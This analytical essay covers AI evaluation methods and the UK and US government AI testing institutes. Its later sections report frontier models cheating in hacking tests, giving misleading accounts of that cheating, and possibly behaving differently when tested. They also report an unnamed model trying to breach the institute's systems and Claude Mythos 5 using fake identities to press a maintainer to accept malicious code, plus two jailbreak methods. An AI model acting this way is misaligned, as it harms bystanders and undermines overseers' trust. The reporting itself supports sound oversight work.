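Tuning on separate questions protects the final score from bias but makes it less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions would have only 40 to 60 left for the final score. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error would be between 5 and 6 points, compared with 2.8 points on the full set. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small benchmark would benefit from tuning on fewer questions or adding more to the benchmark.

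To address faults like those in the joint tests, the guidance also advises evaluators to keep full logs, check automated judges against people and record which company hosted the model, because hosts sometimes run a compressed version that performs worse. To detect a badly hosted model, it suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is a sensible way to find faults but risky for an independent body, because evaluators who look for errors only when they disagree with the developer will tend to correct their scores towards the developer's. Five trial questions are also too few for this comparison, since a model with a true score of 80% would get all five right about a third of the time.

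The guidance covers only tests that a computer can score, and mainly tests of ability that already exist. It leaves out:

- how to build a new test, and how to interpret the results of any test
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- agents
- assessments by experts in a field
- propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift, or how much a model helps people do something
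- open-world evaluations, a new and less structured kind of test.

Governments set up these institutes largely to study dangers, and most of the evidence about dangers comes from the kinds of test on this list. The Network had reason to start with simpler, automated tests, since new evaluators are likely to run those first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for further guidance and summarises members' papers on the open questions. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons. France's institute recommends that evaluators short of money first work out which results would change a decision.

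### NIST's drafts

NIST AI 800-2, the draft that influenced the Network's consensus, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Its three parts deal with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Both the draft and the Network's guidance are voluntary, and the guidance still cited the January draft in July.

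CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, although NIST's cryptographers now publish the comments they receive. Readers would benefit from knowing what AI companies asked NIST to change, even though AI 800-2 cannot hide a back door as a random number generator can.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models to argue that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. One always fails on the same 30%, so its owner can give those tasks to a person. The other fails on different tasks each time, so its owner cannot tell when to step in. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to repeat each task and to measure whether small changes in wording cause failures, whether an agent can predict its own failures, and how much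 harm the failures do. In their data, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

They also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key distort some measurements more than others. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed questions with known errors from a customer service benchmark, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success.

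NIST has also begun to cover one of the subjects the Network left out. In November 2026 it released SP 2400-801, a draft on measuring uplift. Uplift studies usually divide people at random into a group that may use the model and a group that may not, then compare the groups' results. Testing people costs far more than running benchmark questions, so samples are often small and the uncertainty large. If 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 24, so the study would not show that the model helped.

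### Two kinds of accuracy

Evaluators often confuse two quantities that a benchmark score can be used to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on every possible question of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) explain this distinction in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). They warn that some common methods give invalid estimates of uncertainty because they do not separate the two.

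GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 questions, according to Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*. If a model answers 80% of them correctly on one attempt, the standard error for generalised accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. A rival that scores 84% may be no better on science questions in general.

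The uncertainty for benchmark accuracy is smaller, because the questions are fixed and only the model's answers can vary. Suppose the model always gets 139 of the questions right, always gets 20 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 39. It would still average about 80%, but the standard error for benchmark accuracy would be only 1.6 points. Asking each question ten times would reduce it to 0.5 points. This would reduce the standard error for generalised accuracy only from 2.8 to 2.4 points, because repeating the same questions provides little information about how the model would do on new ones.

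Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population. If a − d is 1.39, the model has an 80% chance of success. On a question one unit harder, its chance falls to about 60%.

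NIST's *New Report* summarises a trial of the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the method gave similar scores to a simple average but narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

The method can also reveal differences that average scores don't show. Models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning puzzles, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. A model tended to get each penguin question consistently right or consistently wrong, but was more likely to get the same fallacy question right once and wrong the next time. Adding new questions would therefore be more useful for improving the penguin estimate, and repeating questions more useful for the fallacy estimate.

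No formula can show that a benchmark represents the larger population of questions. Benchmark developers rarely draw questions at random from a defined list, so "similar questions" can mean whatever the evaluator chooses. Generalised accuracy has a clear meaning only if someone defines that population.

### The effect of computing budget

A token limit caps how long a model can work on a task, and it hardly mattered in the 2025 joint exercise. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make much better use of extra tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, UK AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled,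 so each further gain required twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

The tests were still affordable. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, although longer tasks and larger budgets would quickly increase the cost.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 12 models and seven benchmarks in hacking, software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. The researchers gave the models larger budgets and let them submit new answers and summarise their earlier work when it grew too long. Scores kept rising beyond the usual budget on several benchmarks, and newer models usually gained more. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

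In some of McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the models learned whether each answer was right before trying again. That is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but not for a patient who asks a medical question. A score obtained with this feedback can therefore overstate what a model would do without it. The mathematics results also rest on only 12 problems. But the researchers used simple, general techniques, and a determined user could probably get better performance from the models than they did.

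The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. UK AISI reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models from the previous year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

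The 14-hour figure is uncertain. According to UK AISI, the longest task in its suite earlier that year took people 12 hours, so the estimate is probably longer than any task it tested. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that UK AISI kept the 2.5 million limit to make results comparable. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that UK AISI could not calculate a horizon.

Three institutes had used that same limit in the 2025 joint exercise. If they had kept it for newer models, their scores might have agreed closely but all been too low, just as the national kilograms shared an error in 2014. The earlier check would not have prevented this, because it was valid only for the models they had tested.

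UK AISI now tests leading models under several computing limits and recommends publishing a curve of scores against computing power. If the curve is still rising at the end, the last score is only a lower bound. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly considers a raw score adequate where extra spending barely changes it, but says the metric must otherwise account for spending.

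### Is AI ability a stable measurand?

All this gives sceptics a strong argument that a model's "hacking ability", unlike the mass of a steel weight, may be no more than the result of a particular choice of tasks, prompts and budget. If so, a more careful laboratory would only measure the result of its own choices more precisely. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales people use to measure it. The previous year's joint test had given three reading scores for one model.

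Time horizons are meant to avoid this problem by expressing ability in human hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examines what must be true for this to work. The tasks must represent the real work people care about, a simple formula must describe how ability and difficulty combine, and the time a person needs must predict how hard a task is for an AI model. The paper cites research that found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. In hacking and software, by contrast, UK AISI found that human time was a useful guide to how many tokens an agent needs, though individual tasks varied widely.

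Other evidence counts against a single scale of ability. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. NIST found that the question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA Diamond had little to do with how hard the questions were for AI models. One number can still summarise a model's average performance, but it may be a poor guide to how the model will do on a task outside the test.

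A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. According to the Network's guidance, this can happen when something in the prompt suggests a test, even if the model never mentions it. Some models also find shortcuts, such as looking up the answers online. In July 2026 UK AISI reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

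The best reply is that a measurand can depend on its procedure, as Rockwell hardness does. An institute can define its measurand as the share of a stated set of tasks that a model completes with stated tools, prompts, attempts and budget. The three reading scores are then compatible, because each has a different measurand. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) had already proposed treating a benchmark as an instrument, with a stated precision and a smallest difference it can detect. Perrier also sees hope for measurement, and proposes a formal theory that would make different tests comparable.

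Scores defined in this way can be reproducible. Epoch AI, a research group, retested several models on GPQA Diamond and compared its results with the developers'. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. For Qwen 3, the developer reported 71.1% and Epoch AI measured 70.7%. The close agreement is reassuring because developers have an incentive to report high scores, but it comes from one question-and-answer benchmark and one model per developer. Results for agents are harder to reproduce because agents have many settings.

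In reply, UK AISI accepts that no single benchmark is a precise measure, but says that hacking ability grew rapidly across all the models, methods and independent data it examined. That is good evidence of a trend, but less helpful to an official deciding whether one model has crossed a danger threshold, because the answer may depend on the budget.

None of these replies shows how much harm a score implies. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often people make such requests. The model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for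 sexual content, which does not look like a huge difference. But requests for sexual content were also over a hundred times as common in a sample of real conversations. By this formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

Even this corrected rate measures answers rather than injuries. Paul Ehrlich's units similarly measured the strength of antitoxin, while hospital statistics showed its effect on sick children. The nearest equivalents to those statistics for AI are uplift studies and records of real incidents, and the institutes have only begun to agree on how to conduct uplift studies.

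## The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has more money than any other state AI evaluation body, but no law requires companies to give it access to their models. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models. In 2026 one of its tests went badly wrong. Also that year, the American government kept it from accessing the newest American models for a few weeks.

### A start-up inside a ministry

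In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. They told him that AI was advancing faster than they had expected, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile of the institute reprinted in The Star. They helped persuade the government that it needed the institute, which would test their companies' products. Sunak announced it that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

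UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website describes it as "like a startup in the government". AISI lists funding of £66 million a year, priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and over 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024. The budget is roughly nine times the $10 million that its American counterpart expected for 2026. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and some describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty".

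Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, that the institute owed its success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. CEPA's article adds that hiring from the leading AI laboratories helped win those companies' trust. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Adam Beaumont, who became director in 2025, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete had replaced him by September 2026.

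### What companies share and why

The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. The British government also has broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, each of which includes a commitment to work with UK AISI. Microsoft signed an agreement in May 2026.

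Under these arrangements, developers have let UK AISI test models before release. Unlike ordinary customers, UK AISI can also switch off the filters that normally block requests for help with hacking, so it can measure what a model is able to do without them.

OpenAI did not give UK AISI full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which would have helped the institute understand why the models acted as they did. UK AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety work but not the details of training.

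Companies get expert testing in return. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA. In 2026 the institute's red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their flaws, took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. It passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the flaw and reports back. AISI emphasised in 2024 that a state evaluator can also draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack.

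Beaumont says developers keep coming back because the tests are rigorous and reproducible. That may be part of it, but they also risk little by cooperating. UK AISI cannot delay a product, and a company that has let a government test its model can cite the test when it defends the release. The voluntary arrangement would be truly tested only if a company faced a result it badly wanted to avoid.

The arrangement worked well in April 2026, when UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for general release. UK AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

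### A request from Washington

Five months later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. OpenAI had its new Astra model tested there at about the same time. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

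On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes an American official who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

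The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). But the three models had already come out, so a British test could no longer influence their release. The episode also showed that better relations with the companies would not guarantee access, because Anthropic could be willing to share a model and still hold it back at the US government's request.

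### What the public can see

UK AISI publishes reports on individual models, research papers and, since December 2025, a *Frontier AI Trends Report* that combines two years of tests. Its output is large but selective. Up to the end of 2025, the titles and summaries in AISI's list of posts named only five tested models, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. AISI included other results in papers and combined trends, or kept them private. According to the New York Times, the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

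UK AISI is more open about its tools. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations, and later added dozens of ready-made tests. Governments, companies and universities now use Inspect, which makes it easier for another laboratory to repeat a method and find mistakes in it. But Inspect does not let outsiders check a score that UK AISI obtained with secret tasks on an unreleased model. CEPA therefore overstates the case when it presents the software as proof that UK AISI does not keep its methods and findings to itself.

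Some of the institute's findings appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. System cards reach people who don't visit government websites, but the developer writes them and chooses how much of the institute's work to include.

Both the developer and the government can therefore withhold findings. The developer controls its system card and can attach conditions when it shares a model. Because UK AISI is part of a ministry, the government makes the final decision on what the institute publishes. Withholding a full account of how to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot is easy to justify, since publishing it would help people who want to build weapons. It is harder to justify keeping secret which company's model did badly, unless attackers can still exploit the flaw.

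### Cheating in the hacking tests

In July 2026 UK AISI published a finding that affects how far anyone can trust scores for hacking ability. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task. An automated monitor, itself a language model, read the records of the runs and marked those in which the model had tried to cheat. All five models had done so, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

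| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the 475 runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would be about 11% to 17%. If each model had a similar number of runs, the gap between the top and bottom of the table would be too large to attribute to chance, but the differences among OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance. More capable models did not cheat more often, which led UK AISI to think that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

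UK AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating. If it missed one case in five, GPT-5.4's true rate would be nearly 18%. This assumes that the monitor rarely flags runs that involve no cheating, and the institute revised the monitor several times to reduce such errors.

Undetected cheating makes a model appear more capable than it is, so UK AISI staff read through the records by hand before publishing a score. When they catch a model cheating, they have to decide how to score the run. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 10 and fails on 30. Counting the 10 as failures gives a score of 60%. This is a lower bound, because the model might have solved some of those 10 without cheating, so the true figure lies between 60% and 70%. A tight computing budget can also make scores too low, as UK AISI's work on token limits showed.

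Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes insisted that the rules allowed it. Reading their written reasoning was little better, because GPT-5.6 Sol's contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 usually wrote no reasoning for the step in question. UK AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but outsiders cannot test this claim without seeing the records.

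The July report describes how a model tried to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service. This happened during a task that a set-up error had made impossible. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute did not name the model, and it responded by strengthening the security of its systems.

### Ten runs that reached real people

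The cheating report came out on 21 July. From 25 to 28 July, AI agents in another UK AISI test took action against people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. The staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
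| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

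Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. UK AISI had also created unusual conditions by turning off the developers' hacking filters and giving the agents open internet access.

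UK AISI had deliberately opened the connection so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, so no agent had to break out of its test environment to do any of this. UK AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a set-up error led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within its limits. The error does not explain all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

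UK AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It named both models and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. By then it had seen one model use an outside service to attack the institute's systems during an impossible task. Its response to that case had protected the institute but left other people on the internet exposed.

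The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, staff had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and changed how they design tests. AISI's hacking tests no longer have open internet access by default.

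### Why the model did it

On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. UK AISI's researchers rebuilt the original test as a simulation, ran the model in it again and questioned it about what it was allowed to do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

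These results weaken the excuse that the model sincerely believed it was playing a game. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. But their own experiments were simulations, so a model that reasoned "these people are not real" was sometimes factually right, even if its argument was poor.

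Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs out of 43. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were increasingly aware of being tested. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has the same fault as Volkswagen's diesels. The disagreement also shows outsiders that UK AISI did not simply adopt the developer's view.

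### Did the disclosure help?

The incident damaged UK AISI's reputation for running tests safely. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote that it had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*). UK AISI advises others on containing AI agents, but it failed to contain its own days after publicly describing a warning sign.

The disclosure probably strengthened UK AISI's standing. Like the international kilogram bureau when it recorded its 35 µg error, the institute published embarrassing numbers and explained what it had done wrong. The report lists so many of the institute's own mistakes that it is hard to believe it was a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new tools were, though Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected this. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, also confirmed that the agents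 had broken its terms of service.

UK AISI's candour deserves somewhat less credit than candour did in the case of the kilogram, because the institute could hardly have kept the matter quiet. The attempt to insert the code had happened on a public website, where people had challenged it, and the institute had to contact GitHub and others who were affected. Staying silent would have risked a much worse story later. The institute's explanation of its own failures also needs an outside check, and in August it was still settling the scope of an independent review with METR.

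The events that followed the disclosure are mildly encouraging. OpenAI submitted Astra about a month later, and in September the prime minister announced work on standards for the most capable AI systems, in which UK AISI will have a key role. Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 at about the same time, but linked the decision to the US government, not to the incident. None of this can show what would have happened if UK AISI had said less.

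### Powers or cooperation

Two weeks before the incident, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, had called for a dedicated AI regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator could compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identifies harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised UK AISI's technical work as world-class. It complained that testing depends on the companies' consent and is not connected to any body that can act on the results, so the government may identify a danger and be unable to prevent it.

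The Volkswagen case supports the second half of that argument, because the company explained its emissions only after regulators refused to certify its next models. UK AISI has no such regulator to turn to if a developer ignores a serious finding.

Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that companies give a trusted partner more than a law could force them to. CEPA points to the early access, the repairs to GPT-5 and the speed of the Mythos report. (The article's author held a Google public policy fellowship, and Google is one of the developers concerned.) A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to write one that makes engineers explain the model's quirks, help to switch off its filters or repair a weakness overnight. If every finding could lead to a penalty, company lawyers might insist on supplying only what the law demanded. UK AISI's *Towards technical best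 practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to develop good practice with industry that could later inform formal standards.

The evidence for this view comes mostly from cases where both sides wanted the same thing. OpenAI, for example, had its own reasons to stop GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. Such cases cannot show what a company would do if a fix were expensive or delayed a launch.

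The dispute in September strengthens the case for legal powers, but less than it first seems to. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. That would have given it some leverage over Opus 5.5, but much less over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A British law also could not remove pressure from Washington, so it would leave a company facing conflicting demands from two governments, one of which controls the territory where the company keeps its models.

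A separate regulator could hold the power to demand access from companies and rarely use it, while UK AISI continued to test with their cooperation. The United States regulates shop scales in much this way, with NIST supplying the measurement standards and state inspectors enforcing them. Companies would still wonder what UK AISI passed on to the regulator, so the law would have to specify which findings the institute must report.

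### Ties to the companies

The British government funds UK AISI, so unlike Ehrlich's laboratory and Europe's car testers, the institute does not depend on fees from the companies it tests. It is still close to the industry in other ways.

Many of the staff come from AI companies, and some will return to them. The institute needs their knowledge of how models work and where developers might cut corners, but they may also share their former colleagues' assumptions, for instance about which risks matter most. The prospect of a future job is a more direct temptation, because an AI company can offer many times a civil service salary to someone who has just tested its product. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and resolved that conflict of interest by selling his stake after joining. The sale was costly, since the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023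 and by mid-2026 a valuation of $900 billion was in prospect. Selling shares does not remove the conflicts that arise from an engineer's friendships or career prospects.

Joint research makes the institute dependent on AI companies in a subtler way. UK AISI has worked with Anthropic to study how a small amount of corrupted training data can compromise a model, and its partnership with Google DeepMind includes work on monitoring models' written reasoning. Much of this research would be impossible without the companies' data. But researchers halfway through a joint paper have a reason to avoid disputes with the company involved, and companies can influence what the institute studies by offering data on some subjects and not others.

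The strongest pressure on UK AISI is probably its need for access to the next model. A company does not have to threaten to withhold access, since everyone at the institute knows that it is voluntary. Ministers may add to the pressure, because the agreements that commit companies to work with the institute also cover wider cooperation between the government and those companies, which a harsh report could disturb.

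UK AISI's published findings show little sign of leniency toward its partners. It has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and it attributed 17 of the 19 actions in July to a named Anthropic model. On 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. If its main concern had been keeping OpenAI's goodwill, it could have published that result at a better time for the company or kept it private.

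Favouritism would be easier to hide in the work that UK AISI does not publish. Outsiders do not know how many unflattering results it has shared only with the developer, or whether some companies benefit from this more than others. The institute could address much of this concern by publishing a register of the models it has tested, when it had access to them, and a general reason for each result it withholds. The register would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and would show when a company had stopped cooperating.

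## The US institute at NIST, from AISI to CAISSI

The American centre inside NIST tests models from many of the same companies as UK AISI, but with much less money and less control over its own reports. It has had three names since 2023 and lost two directors between April and July 2026. In June 2026 government officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model assessments. It has since released several assessments of Chinese models but none devoted to an American model.

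### Three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In 2024 the institute tested an unreleased model with UK AISI, according to NIST's list of announcements. After Donald Trump returned to office, the institute took no part in an AI summit in Paris. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft announcement that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

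People disagreed about how much else had changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming "more than cosmetic". But Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission" in a statement published by MacKenzie. Both had a point. The centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities, but its 2025 duties, reproduced by SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, also included opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This advocacy gives foreign governments reason to be wary of the centre's test results.

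The third name came from a change in official vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA is rewording its material because of the order, according to its explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, since updated). By late October the centre had its current name. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

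### Money, staff and agreements

ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for the year, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. On that basis UK AISI has almost six times the money, and it has more than three times the staff. The American centre still has excellent people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

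Like UK AISI, the centre depends on companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden years and recently renegotiated their agreements. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would also let it test unreleased models. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes supply versions with weaker safeguards so the centre can look for national security risks.

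Companies get useful findings in return. In earlier work with Anthropic, for example, the centre's testers could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. SecureWorld adds that participating companies help define what counts as a safe model, which may be good for business.

NIST may have leverage that UK AISI seems to lack. It has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before the government buys it. A company that wants those sales would have a commercial reason to submit its models, much as developers of face recognition software do. But this would help only with products the government is considering buying, and a company could still withhold its most dangerous unreleased model.

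Later in May the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, removed the section of its website about the newest agreements, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not explain why. The agreements may well have survived, since two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing leading models.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the centre's director. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House forced him out four days later because of his ties to the company. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

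A government can reasonably worry about a director who used to work for a company the centre tests. But Burns had already dealt with the financial conflict, as UK AISI's chair did by selling his stake in Anthropic. The White House was also hardly a neutral judge of whether Burns was too close to Anthropic, its opponent. His successors could conclude that a finding in Anthropic's favour might endanger their jobs. Burns also didn't have time to build the kind of support among scientists that saved Allen Astin during the battery additive dispute.

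Chris Fall took over and announced the agreements in May. Soon afterwards the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders settled the matter among themselves, and the tests seem to have had little influence.

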